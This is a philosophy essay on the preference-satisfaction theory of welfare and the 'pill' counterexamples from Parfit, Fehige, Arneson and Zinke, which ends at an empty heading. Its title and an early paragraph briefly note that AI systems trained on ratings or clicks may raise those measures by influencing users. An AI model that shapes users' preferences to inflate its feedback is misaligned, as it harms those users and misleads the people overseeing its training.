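# The pill counterexample to maximising preference satisfaction, and its parallels in AI systems trained on feedback

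## What it means to satisfy a preference, and how satisfaction is measured

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself, rather than only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry divides theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for people. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit a person whatever her attitude to them. Desire theorists hold that a person benefits from getting what she wants, a view that economists usually call the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare.

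If welfare is preference satisfaction, we can raise someone's welfare either by changing the world to fit what she wants or by changing what she wants to fit the world. In the pill counterexample, a drug gives a person preferences that are very easy to meet. The theory counts this as a gain, but the example is meant to show that changing her preferences can fail to benefit her. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train a system to maximise ratings, clicks or a learned estimate of what users want, because influencing users may raise the number as effectively as serving them.

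### Preferences and what satisfies them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A desire, in ordinary speech, has a single object. The difference seldom matters in debates about welfare, since someone who wants a parcel to arrive by Friday also prefers that it arrive by Friday rather than later. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) accordingly treats "preferentism" and "desire satisfactionism" as two names for one view.

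Economists often treat preferences as rankings of bundles of goods, while most philosophers treat them as rankings of propositions, or states of affairs. The philosophers' choice suits a theory of welfare better. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house or build one, so she cares about the result rather than the goods. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, follows economists in reading preferences as "total" comparative evaluations, which reflect the person's moral commitments as well as her tastes.

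A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Suppose Nora posts a birthday present to her brother abroad and wants it to reach him by Friday. It arrives on Thursday, but he forgets to tell her, and she frets all weekend. Her preference was satisfied, although she didn't feel satisfied. If the parcel is instead still in a depot on Friday but the courier's website shows it as delivered, Nora is pleased even though her preference has not been satisfied.

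Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, states the standard position that people may well enjoy learning that they have got what they wanted, but the satisfaction of the preference does not depend on the enjoyment. Some desire theorists find this too permissive. Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a sick stranger, strongly hoping he recovers and never hearing of him again. The stranger recovers. It seems odd to say that this makes Parfit's own life go better, and one remedy is to count only satisfactions the person is aware of. But this implies that a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about, which many people reject. Even with an awareness condition, what the person wants must actually be the case, so Nora's false delivery notice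 does not benefit her on either version.

### Why the theory attracts economists and philosophers

The theory's rise among economists had much to do with measurement. Heathwood traces it from A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Pigou proposed to measure those states indirectly with money, through the desires that lead people to spend it. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the desires. By 1977 John Harsanyi was defending "preference autonomy", the principle that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

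Harsanyi's principle also expresses the theory's moral appeal. An official who adopts it defers to each person's own ranking and doesn't have to decide which pursuits are worthwhile. Philosophers have added an argument from what Peter Railton and others call internalism about well-being, the idea that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat compelling if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. Heathwood adds that the theory can explain why knowledge and friendship seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them. For the rare person who truly doesn't want them, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that they don't benefit her as that they do.

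These considerations are stronger when a person's preferences are fixed than when somebody else can alter them. The instruction to defer to Nora's wants is clear as long as her wants do not depend on what the deferring party does. Railton's principle, as stated, does not settle whether the attitudes that matter are the ones she has now or the ones somebody could give her.

### The satisfaction score

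To see exactly where a change of preferences enters, it helps to write the theory as a formula. Let *w* be the state of the world and *p* the set of a person's preferences, and let each preference *i* in *p* have a strength *sᵢ* greater than zero. Then

S(w, p) = (sum of *sᵢ* over the preferences in *p* that *w* satisfies) − (sum of *sᵢ* over the preferences in *p* that *w* frustrates).

Suppose Nora wants a parcel to arrive on time with strength 5, a promotion with strength 8 and a dry weekend with strength 2. The parcel arrives on time and the weekend is dry, but she does not get the promotion. Her score is 5 + 2 − 8 = −1. If her manager then promotes her, the score rises to 15. If she instead stops caring about the promotion, it rises to 7. And if she comes to want to stay in her present post with strength 8, it also rises to 15, although her job has not changed.

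The formula is simple because it rests on several assumptions, and a preference theorist can dispute each of them.

A bare ranking shows that Nora prefers the promotion to the dry weekend, but not how strongly. F. P. Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to derive strengths of preference from preferences over gambles. Suppose that Nora ranks A above B and B above C, and that she is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Then B lies seven tenths of the way from C up to A. The result is an interval scale, on which the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful but the unit is arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius. The arbitrary unit does no harm while her preferences stay fixed, but it is a problem when comparing S(w, *p*) with S(w, *p′*), where *p′* is her set of preferences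 after a change. Her preferences over gambles before and after the change don't establish that a strength of 8 is the same amount in both sets. The comparison requires something else, such as how strongly she feels or how hard she would try to get what she prefers.

Preferences must also be orderly to be represented by numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and who may have no preference for further reflection to uncover. It also describes a buyer of Christmas ornaments who bases each comparison on a different ball, and so prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. No assignment of numbers can represent this circular ranking.

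Adding up the strengths of a person's preferences treats those preferences as independent of one another, although a person who wants a left shoe usually wants it only together with the right one. Most theorists exclude merely instrumental desires from the sum. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her ski trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Heathwood reports less agreement on whether a desire should count for more the longer a person holds it.

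The main rival to summing is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead, and count that life as best for her. The two methods can disagree, because a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction in total. One reason Heathwood keeps the sum is that it answers the objection that the desire theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. Critics argue that if a well-informed person always does what she most wants, and what she most wants is best for her, she can never knowingly act against her own interest. On a summing theory she can, because the outcome a parent most wants, for example, may contain less satisfaction for her than the alternative.

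Lastly, people's preferences change in the ordinary course of life, and S(w, p) has no value until someone specifies which preferences *p* contains. Heathwood describes a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads the idea when the day comes. It seems right to heed the dread, which suggests that past desires do not count. But suppose he will spend years regretting that he stayed on the ground. The sum depends on whether it covers his desires before the birthday, on the day or afterwards.

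### What gets recorded

Nobody observes S directly, so economists, governments and companies infer it from records of what people choose, what they would pay, how they answer surveys, how they rate products and what they click on. Here, "measured satisfaction" means any such record.

Choices have the longest history as a measure of preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, which would have closed any gap between the two. Most economists have not followed him. A choice depends on what the chooser believes as well as what she wants, so Nora may pick the slower courier because she thinks it is faster. Choices also shift with features of the situation that don't affect anyone's welfare. Fumagalli describes a cautious response by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as unambiguously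 better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with the framing, Bernheim and Rangel leave the comparison undetermined unless they can show that she made a mistake about the options.

Willingness to pay is the usual measure in cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst adds up what people would pay for a policy's benefits and compares the total with its costs. It provides a common unit, but it reflects how much money people have as well as how much they care. It is also unstable, as Fumagalli notes, because the sums people offer for the same good can differ with framing. He thinks it sensible to work with a range. Weimer's book on how analysts should handle such anomalies includes the unexpectedly large differences between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up.

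The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole these days. Their answers express a judgement or a feeling, so they are closer to measuring whether people feel satisfied than whether their preferences are satisfied in the formula's sense. A star rating is like a survey with one question about one item, and a click is a choice that a person makes quickly and with little information. Companies can collect millions of ratings and clicks at almost no cost, which is a good reason to use them but doesn't show that they are accurate. For example, Nora may well give the courier five stars when she reads the false delivery notice.

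### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, which the argument so far has assumed. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman extends the point to preferences that are informed and rational. Hausman and McPherson nevertheless defend the practice of welfare economics, because they take preferences to be *evidence* of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whichever philosophical theory of the good is true.

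Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions that must hold before an official may follow Hausman in treating a person's choice as evidence of what is good for her. She must have true beliefs about the options, be a competent judge of what is good for her, and be aiming at her own good. Someone might knowingly drink water containing arsenic because only her death will persuade the authorities that the supply is poisoned. Her choice reveals what she prefers on the whole, but it is no evidence that drinking the water is good for her, because she is not aiming at her own good.

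An official who has no theory of welfare needs some way of telling when the conditions hold. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that such platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys and other social indicators just as well as they support choices, so the account gives no reason to follow choices when the measures disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes the related complaint that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. Both criticisms seem fair, but they are aimed at the priority given to preferences over other indicators. They don't refute the more modest claim that a sensible adult's preferences about her own affairs are some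 evidence of what is good for her.

Fumagalli defends a qualified form of the older position, on which satisfying suitably informed preferences constitutes welfare. The disagreement affects how we should treat changed preferences. If satisfaction constitutes welfare, a new preference that the world already satisfies adds directly to a person's welfare, unless the theorist finds a reason to exclude it. If preferences are only evidence of what is good for her, the new preference adds nothing by itself. It matters only if it indicates something about her good, and a preference that somebody produced in her because it was easy to satisfy is a poor indicator.

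### Two gaps

A rise in measured satisfaction can therefore mislead in two quite different ways.

In the first case, the record improves without any increase in satisfaction. The courier has its five stars, but the parcel is in the depot and S(w, p) is no higher than before. This is a failure of measurement, and better measurement can in principle fix it. For example, the courier could ask the brother whether the parcel arrived.

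In the second case, satisfaction itself goes up because the preferences have changed. The score moves from S(w, *p*) to S(w, *p′*), while *w* stays the same in every respect that the person originally cared about. Heathwood mentions subliminal advertising that makes people want some silly gadget, and asks whether they really benefit when they get it. The buyers want the gadget and have it, so an accurate survey or a record of what they spent would correctly show that their preference is satisfied, and more accurate measurement would not change the result.

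Whether the second case is a gap depends on one's theory of welfare. If welfare is just S(w, p), for whatever preferences the person has at the time, then the new score is a real improvement in the person's life. Anyone who says that the buyers have gained nothing, or that Nora is no better off for having lost her ambition, must think that something besides the current score matters, such as the preferences they had before, how they came by the new ones, or some good that does not depend on their preferences.

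## The pill cases and how the counterexample works

Philosophers who think that something matters besides how well a person's preferences are currently satisfied have mostly argued from imagined cases. Some cases give a person a new preference, while others remove preferences she had. The two kinds of case support different conclusions, and a revision to the theory that handles one may not handle the other.

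### From bare persons to the preference adjustment machine

John Rawls raised the objection in 1982, without mentioning a drug, when he compared his own theory of justice with utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible. He considered a function that calculates a person's overall satisfaction from her circumstances, such as her income, rights and opportunities, and from her own characteristics, including her abilities, final ends and desires. If satisfaction is all that counts, she has as much reason to adjust her desires as to improve her circumstances. Rawls called someone who thinks this way a "bare person". In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke quotes his complaint that such people must be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" when this promises more satisfaction overall. Rawls thought we could make psychological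 sense of them only by assuming that they are pursuing an agreeable feeling. A preference theorist who denies that satisfaction is a feeling cannot explain them this way.

*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) reports Brian Barry's 1989 reply that the theory is more plausible if it values satisfying the wants a person actually has. Rawls's charge is also incomplete, because he describes an unattractive attitude to one's own commitments but gives no example in which the theory implies the wrong level of welfare for someone.

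Parfit (1984) gives a counterexample in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines telling someone who accepts the theory that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if she does not fulfil it within an hour. She need not worry about this, because Parfit will give her ample supplies. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she will spend the rest of her days as she does now.

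Parfit calls theories that add up desires, as S(w, p) does, "Summative". The woman would probably prefer not to become an addict and would always regret becoming one, but this preference may be much weaker than her desire each morning for the drug. If her dislike of being an addict has strength 8 and each morning's desire has strength 9, her total rises by one point a day for the rest of her life, even when we count the dislike afresh every day, as we do the desire. Parfit finds it implausible that she benefits at all. He has removed all pleasure from the case, so any benefit has to come solely from her getting what she wants.

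Christoph Fehige's example involves no addiction. Someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Fehige, as quoted by Dietz, asks whether we have "really done her a favour", and he expects the answer no. Kate has no supplies to carry around and nothing to regret, and she keeps every preference she had before. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) concludes more generally that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. He calls this view antifrustrationism.

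In Richard Arneson's 2006 case, a pill removes the commitments a person already has. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and relatives, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately remove these desires, without hardship, and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows that it would raise his lifetime preference satisfaction. The case turns Rawls's worry about abandoning attachments into a specific choice, which Arneson is free to decline.

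Zinke takes the same idea to its limit with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every frustrated preference and then creates a preference, as strong as possible, for everything that is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann will strongly want it to be even once she plugs in. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will want that too. Zinke is discussing preference utilitarianism, which says we morally ought to maximise everybody's satisfaction. The conclusion therefore goes beyond what is good for Ann, because the theory implies that we ought to plug in ourselves and everyone else. Zinke adds that this result seems just as wrong if the machine can only change the content of preferences people already have.

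### A worked example

Suppose Ines wants to stay close to her sister with strength 5, to play the cello in her town's orchestra with strength 3 and to own a house by the sea with strength 2. She is close to her sister and plays in the orchestra but doesn't own the house, so her score is 5 + 3 − 2 = +6. A pill would replace all three preferences with two new ones, each of strength 10: to watch a certain quiz show every evening and to collect bus tickets. After taking it she would do both, and her score would be +20. She would also lose touch with her sister, sell the cello and never buy the house. By her original preferences, that outcome scores −5 − 3 − 2 = −10.

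In her ordinary life Ines neither watches the quiz show nor collects tickets, so there are four scores altogether.

| | By her original preferences | By the preferences the pill gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Her ordinary life | +6 | −20 |
| Her life after the pill | −10 | +20 |

The standard theory judges each life by the preferences she would have while living it. It therefore compares +6 with +20, leaves out the −10, and favours the pill.

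There is a good reason for comparing the lives in this way, though it may look like an elementary mistake. Parfit explains it with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Suppose he would be glad afterwards of whichever he chose. If the preferences he ends up with settled which evening was better, the evening at home would be better if he stayed in and the party would be better if he went out. Each would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit's remedy is to consider the preferences he would have in both alternatives and how strong they would be. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening. This is a sensible way to choose an evening, but if we apply the same method to Ines, +20 beats +6.

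### What happens when preferences can vary

Suppose an adviser's job is to make Ines's score as high as possible. If the adviser can change only the world, her preferences stay fixed at the original set, *p₀*, and the task is to find the *w* that maximises S(w, *p₀*). For example, the adviser might help her save for the house, which would bring her score to +10.

Now let the adviser change her preferences as well. The best available score cannot go down, because leaving her preferences alone is still one of the options. In symbols,

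max over *w* and *p* of S(w, p) ≥ max over *w* of S(w, *p₀*).

Ines's original preferences, *p₀*, do not appear on the left-hand side, so the adviser's instructions set no limit on how poorly the chosen outcome may satisfy them. The adviser need not want to frustrate Ines, and her original preferences may still be well satisfied if that happens to be easy. But they have no influence on the choice once a different set would give a higher score.

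If there is no limit to how strong a preference can be, the adviser can always raise the score by strengthening one of Ines's satisfied preferences, so there is no maximum. If there is a limit, the adviser does best by copying Zinke's machine. Suppose there is a fixed list of 1,000 yes-or-no matters that Ines might care about, and the greatest possible strength is 10. The machine gives her a preference of strength 10 for the actual answer to each, and she scores 10,000. She would also score 10,000 if every answer were reversed, since the machine would then give her the opposite preferences. The maximum is the same in a good harvest as in a famine, so a theory that seemed to show how to improve the world gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

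In practice cost would often break the tie. Zinke imagines a starving man, Ben. We could give him food or make him want to die. If persuasion is cheaper than food, an adviser who cares only about the score has a reason to persuade him.

### The argument in numbered steps

We can now state the counterexample as an argument.

1. A person is better off in whichever outcome gives her the higher satisfaction score.
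2. The score for an outcome counts every preference she would have in that outcome, whatever its origin.
3. The strengths of her preferences before and after a change are comparable on a single scale.
4. A pill could give her preferences that produce a higher score than she would otherwise have had.
5. Therefore, in such a case, taking the pill would make her better off.
6. In at least some such cases, taking the pill would not make her better off.
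7. Therefore at least one of premises 1 to 4 is false.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the standard theory. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the theory must reject a premise, and which one they reject largely determines what kind of theory is left.

The most direct defence is to deny premise 6 and accept that the pill is good for her. Zinke tells readers who are untroubled by the machine that the rest of the paper will not interest them. Dietz says the force of such examples is open to dispute and cites Heathwood's criticism of the drug case. Anyone who gives this defence still has to explain why the pill seems so unattractive.

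Most proposed repairs deny premise 2 by not counting some preferences. Barry would count only the preferences a person already has. Parfit would count only "global" preferences, which concern the person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He warns against the quickest repair, which is to ignore any desire the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that the pain cannot be bad for her.

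Hedonists and objective-list theorists reject premise 1, and so does Hausman, who treats preferences as evidence of welfare. Fehige rejects it for a narrower reason. He agrees that frustrated preferences make things worse, but denies that satisfying a preference is better than not having it. In his view, a higher S therefore need not be an improvement.

Premise 3 is open to doubt because choices among gambles give no common unit for comparing the strengths of preferences before and after the pill. Without such a unit, it is meaningless to say that +20 exceeds +6. This reply stops the theory from recommending the pill, but it gives her no welfare-based reason to refuse it. As Arneson describes the result, if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The reply also threatens many ordinary judgements, such as the judgement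 that some upbringings are better for a child than others, because a child's preferences change a great deal as she grows up.

Someone might object to premise 4 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Ines may want nobody to tamper with her love of music, and if this higher-order preference is strong enough, frustrating it could outweigh the satisfaction the pill adds. Zinke answers that the pill should change the higher-order preference first, so that Ines no longer minds the tampering and it frustrates none of her preferences. If she has preferences about those preferences in turn, the pill must start with the highest-order one, and if the hierarchy has no top, it must change all of them at once. Zinke allows one exception, a preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, which nobody could remove without violating it. Even so, enough new satisfactions could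 outweigh that single preference.

Zinke's answer depends on premise 2, because the higher-order preference stops counting only because the score excludes preferences that Ines no longer has. Someone who thinks her earlier objection still counts after the pill has removed it should therefore reject premise 2, and need not reject premise 4. The exchange does show that higher-order preferences offer no protection if they can be changed too.

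### Creating, deleting and replacing preferences

A pill can create a preference, delete one, or replace one with another, which combines the other two. How much each operation improves the score depends on the scoring rule. The table shows the results for Ines under three rules: the sum S, the share of her total preference strength that is satisfied, and the number of her frustrated preferences.

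| What the pill does | Sum | Share satisfied | Frustrated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +6 | 80% | 1 |
| Creates one satisfied preference of strength 10 | +16 | 90% | 1 |
| Deletes her wish for a house by the sea | +8 | 100% | 0 |
| Deletes all three preferences | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Replaces all three with two satisfied ones of strength 10 | +20 | 100% | 0 |

Creating satisfied preferences raises the sum, which is limited only by how many preferences a person can hold and how strongly she can hold them. It also raises the share, up to 100 per cent, because any frustrated preferences become a smaller fraction of the total. It does not change the count of frustrated preferences.

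Deleting a frustrated preference improves the result under all three rules. Once Ines no longer wants the house, however, her sum is +8, and deleting any other preference would lower it. A drug that left her wanting nothing would reduce the sum to 0, which is worse than her ordinary life. If we count only frustrations, the same drug gives the best possible result, because she would have none. Switching from the sum to the count to block the creation of easily satisfied preferences therefore makes total indifference look ideal.

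Replacement improves all three results for Ines. It clears away her one frustration and adds large satisfactions in the same step.

The published cases threaten different rules, although they are sometimes treated as interchangeable, and a theory can handle Kate's pill correctly but fail on Arneson's. Kate's pill only creates a preference, so it raises the sum and leaves the number of frustrated preferences unchanged, which fits Fehige's claim that it does her no good. Parfit's drug creates a series of satisfied desires but frustrates an existing one, the desire not to be an addict, so a rule that counted only frustrations would reject it. The same rule would favour Zinke's machine for anyone with even one frustrated preference, and it would favour Arneson's pill if his present life frustrates more of his desires than the new one would.

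### How much of the intuition survives

Several details of these stories could make a reader recoil for reasons unrelated to the value of satisfied preferences. We need to change those details to find out how much support premise 6 has.

In some of the cases a second person interferes. Parfit announces that he will inject the drug, and somebody gives Kate her pill. Most people object to tampering with another person's mind, but Premise 6 is about benefit, and it is possible to wrong someone and benefit her at the same time, as a doctor might by secretly treating a patient who had refused. So suppose that Ines takes the pill by mistake, thinking it is an aspirin. Nobody has coerced or deceived her, but her friends would probably still be sorry about what had happened to her. An accident is a better test than a voluntary choice because if Ines knowingly chose the pill, she presumably had some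 original preference for taking it, and the outcome would no longer score −10 by her original preferences.

The new tastes are also unimpressive, since few people admire a life of quiz shows and bus tickets, or of mindless work and television. But that complaint applies equally to someone who has always had such tastes. Parfit mentions Rawls's example of a man who prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could make great progress in a useful branch of mathematics. This man is a problem for the preference theory even though he has taken no pill. To separate the problem of unimpressive tastes from the problem of the pill, suppose the pill gives Ines a passion for marine biology and another for teaching it, each of strength 10. The numbers in her example stay the same. Yet the pill now seems much less bad, and some people would call it a fair exchange, which suggests that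 much of the force of Arneson's version comes from the sermons and the television. Others will still think that Ines has lost something that the biology does not make up for.

The pill also harms other people: Sam loses a spouse and Ines's sister loses a sister. We can remove this harm by supposing that the sister takes a similar pill and no longer misses Ines, and that the orchestra has another cellist waiting. These changes make the case less cruel, but they don't bring back anything Ines originally wanted.

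Parfit's drug case has its own complications. It is hard to imagine an extremely strong desire that is neither pleasant nor painful, and a reader may picture an ordinary craving instead, or worry that the supplies will run out. The case also adds up a very long series of similar satisfactions, which some people distrust for separate reasons. Parfit gives another example, in which no one's preferences are tampered with. He compares fifty years of an extremely good life with an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. If the second life is long enough, its small daily satisfactions add up to the greater sum, but he does not believe it is the better life. Some of the resistance to the drug case may therefore come from distrust of such sums. Ines's example raises this worry less, since it involves only two new preferences.

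Kate's case has the opposite weakness. Her new preference is about a tree, and many preference theorists already exclude preferences that are not about the person's own life, for the same reason they exclude the hope in Parfit's example that the stranger recovers. They can therefore agree that Kate gains nothing without conceding that created preferences are worthless. We can fix this by having the pill make Kate want her own front door to be red, which it already is. Giving her the pill still seems a poor favour, but the colour of a door is so trivial that it is hard to give this intuition much weight.

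After these changes, the intuition that remains depends on whether the pill creates a preference or replaces one. When it only creates one, the person seems to have gained nothing, because the want and its satisfaction arrived together and she needed neither. Dietz connects this with the idea that desires and beliefs have different "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. Making ourselves want what we already have would then be like making our beliefs true by rearranging the world to match them, and Dietz says that it may strike us as "a kind of cheating". The comparison explains why creating the preference looks odd, but a defender can answer that welfare is not a game with rules, and that a person who has what she wants is no worse off because she had it before she wanted it.

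The objection is stronger when the pill replaces preferences. Ines cared about her sister and her music, and she has lost both. The gain meant to compensate her counts as a gain only by preferences the pill produced. This supports the claim that the pill makes her worse off, whereas Kate's case supports at most the claim that her pill does no good.

Neither objection rules out every change of preference, and Zinke describes two that seem welcome. In one, a teenage girl longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, so her parents encourage an interest in painting or sport. In the other, a couple can afford only one honeymoon trip and insist on going together, but he wants the sea and she wants the mountains. They ask a friend for help, and the friend tries to bring their wishes into line. In both cases a preference will be frustrated whatever anyone does. The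 girl won't become a pop star even if her parents leave her alone, so their encouragement leaves her little or no worse off by her original preferences, whereas the pill takes Ines from +6 to −10 by the same standard.

Zinke suggests a principle that would draw the line in roughly this place: we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. But if only satisfaction has value, it is hard to justify giving a preference priority merely because someone already has it. Zinke thinks the real reasons for doing so involve autonomy, personal identity or being the author of one's own preferences, and that a purely preference-based view has no natural place for them. A preference theorist might accept this and still keep premise 5. Ines would then be better off after taking the pill, and her reasons for refusing it would come from something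 other than her own welfare.

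## Counting only the preferences a person already has

Zinke found no reason, within a theory that values only satisfaction, to give priority to the preferences people already have. Brian Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, had argued that these preferences do have priority if we state the theory correctly. He was replying to Rawls's complaint about bare persons. As Dietz explains the reply, Rawls takes the value of satisfaction to mean that it would be good for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry grants that anyone who believes this should be willing to give up her attachments for a higher total. But he thinks it more plausible that what is good is for people to get the things they actually want. Someone who holds this view has no reason to acquire new wants just because the world already satisfies them.

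In a note, Barry discusses the film *O God, You Devil*, in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, while somebody else takes over his old house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this was not the bargain, and Barry agrees, because the man wanted his songs to be hits and everything else to stay the same. The film is only a partial parallel to the pill. Ines has nothing to complain about after the pill, but the songwriter complains because he still has his old wants, so even the standard score S(w, p) would reflect his loss.

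Barry modelled his position on a slogan from population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. Jan Narveson had written that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry's version, which Dietz quotes, is "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires."

Robert Goodin replied to Barry in *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991). He objected that wants have no moral claims apart from the people who have them, and that utilitarians should care about how those people's lives go. He also observed that a potential preference becomes actual once somebody instils it, just as a potential person becomes actual at birth. This makes Barry's phrase "actually have" difficult to apply, because Ines actually wants to play in the orchestra before the pill and actually wants bus tickets after it.

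### Proactive and reactive views

Dietz calls the two positions in Barry's slogan proactive and reactive. On the proactive view, a person benefits from acquiring a new preference that is then satisfied. On the reactive view, she benefits only from the satisfaction of preferences she already has, though the theorist must specify what "already" means. The standard score is proactive, since it rises whenever someone gains a satisfied preference.

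Everyday experience gives the proactive view some support. Heathwood points out that we seem to benefit a friend when we introduce her to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love. A person who cares about hardly anything also seems to be missing something, even if she gets the few things she wants. And most people would agree that giving someone a desire that will be frustrated makes her life worse. If so, it would be natural for a new satisfied desire to make it better.

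A reactive theorist can explain why the hobby is good for the friend without counting the new desire. She probably wanted to enjoy herself before she heard of pottery, and the pottery satisfies that older preference. St. Jules argues similarly in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that people who change their own tastes through practice usually want to do so.

Explaining why death is bad is harder on the reactive view. On the usual account, death harms a person by depriving her of goods she would otherwise have had. A proactive theorist can include the satisfaction of desires she would have formed later, while a reactive theorist can include only the satisfaction of desires she already has. But newborn babies have no desires about the decades ahead, and neither do some carefree teenagers or recently heartbroken people. Dietz finds it plausible that a good life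 would still be a great benefit to them. A general wish for enjoyment may explain why the teenager would benefit, but it is hard to attribute such a wish to the baby.

Parfit's drug and Kate's pill give the reactive view intuitive support, as does the thought that making desires fit the world gets their direction of fit backwards. Dietz adds an argument from the philosopher Connie Rosati, who holds that what is good for someone must be suited to her. She says that after hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination, a person may care about things that are as alien to her as things she could never care about, because she has been changed to fit them. On this view, the quiz show may not suit Ines even after she has taken the pill. If Rosati is right, Railton's requirement that a person's good not be alien to her favours the attitudes she has now over those that somebody could give her.

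Dietz also argues that the proactive view is less subjective than it looks. It holds that people should acquire satisfied desires whether or not they care about having more of them, much as hedonism holds that people should acquire pleasure whether or not they care about it. Satisfaction then works like the only item on an objective list. This seems to me the best argument for the reactive view, because it relies on the reason many people accepted a preference theory in the first place rather than on reactions to strange drugs.

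The two views can disagree even when the totals are equal. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) says that the desire theory faces a "problem of prudential neutrality" because it apparently gives a self-interested person no reason to prefer satisfying a desire to replacing it with an equally strong desire that is satisfied. If Ines buys her house by the sea, her score rises from +6 to +10. If she instead stops wanting the house and comes to want, with strength 2, the flat she already lives in, her score also rises to +10. A reactive theorist would say that only buying the house gives her something she already wanted.

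### Desires that are satisfied from the start

*Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) raises a problem for the proactive view that arises even without a pill. A desire is trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. For example, Gertrude turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70. She wants this for its own sake, because she thinks a good life should reach a certain length. The desire is a common one and concerns her own life, and she would keep it if fully informed. On the proactive view, her score rises by the strength of the desire as soon as she forms it.

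Gertrude might be grateful or glad to have lived so long, and those feelings could well be good for her. Hemmerich asks us to set them aside and suppose that she merely forms the desire. It then seems implausible that her life has improved. Hemmerich finds it even more absurd that her life should improve again when she forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55.

The extra desires add less to the argument than Hemmerich thinks, because anyone who lives past 70 has also lived past 65. A preference theorist could say that counting each of them means counting the same thing several times. Hemmerich replies with the example of Halima, who is adopting a child called Irene. Halima wants to care for Irene as her child, and she has also always wanted to be a mother. Satisfying the first desire entails satisfying the second, yet both seem to count. But Halima's two desires reflect different concerns,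 one for Irene and one for the kind of life she hoped to have, whereas Gertrude's desires seem to reflect just one. The original desire to live past 70 is therefore the better test, and it is a good one because nobody has drugged Gertrude or taken anything from her.

We might try to solve the problem by ignoring any desire that is already satisfied when the person forms it. Hemmerich shows that whether a desire counts can then depend on a trivial difference in timing. Suppose that one second before her fiftieth birthday, Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past 50. That desire counts, but it would not if she formed it a second later.

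It would be implausible to avoid this by also ignoring desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. Suppose Eve longs to see her friend Florence. Seeing Florence would then benefit Eve if they arranged to have coffee, but not if they happened to be in the same train carriage and were bound to meet when they got off. If we instead ignored every desire that is almost certain to be satisfied, a person would gain nothing from eating her favourite lunch when she can easily get it. These failures suggest that ease of satisfaction isn't the problem with Gertrude's desire. On the reactive view, the problem is that she had no need of the desire before it arrived.

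### Two tests for a reactive theory

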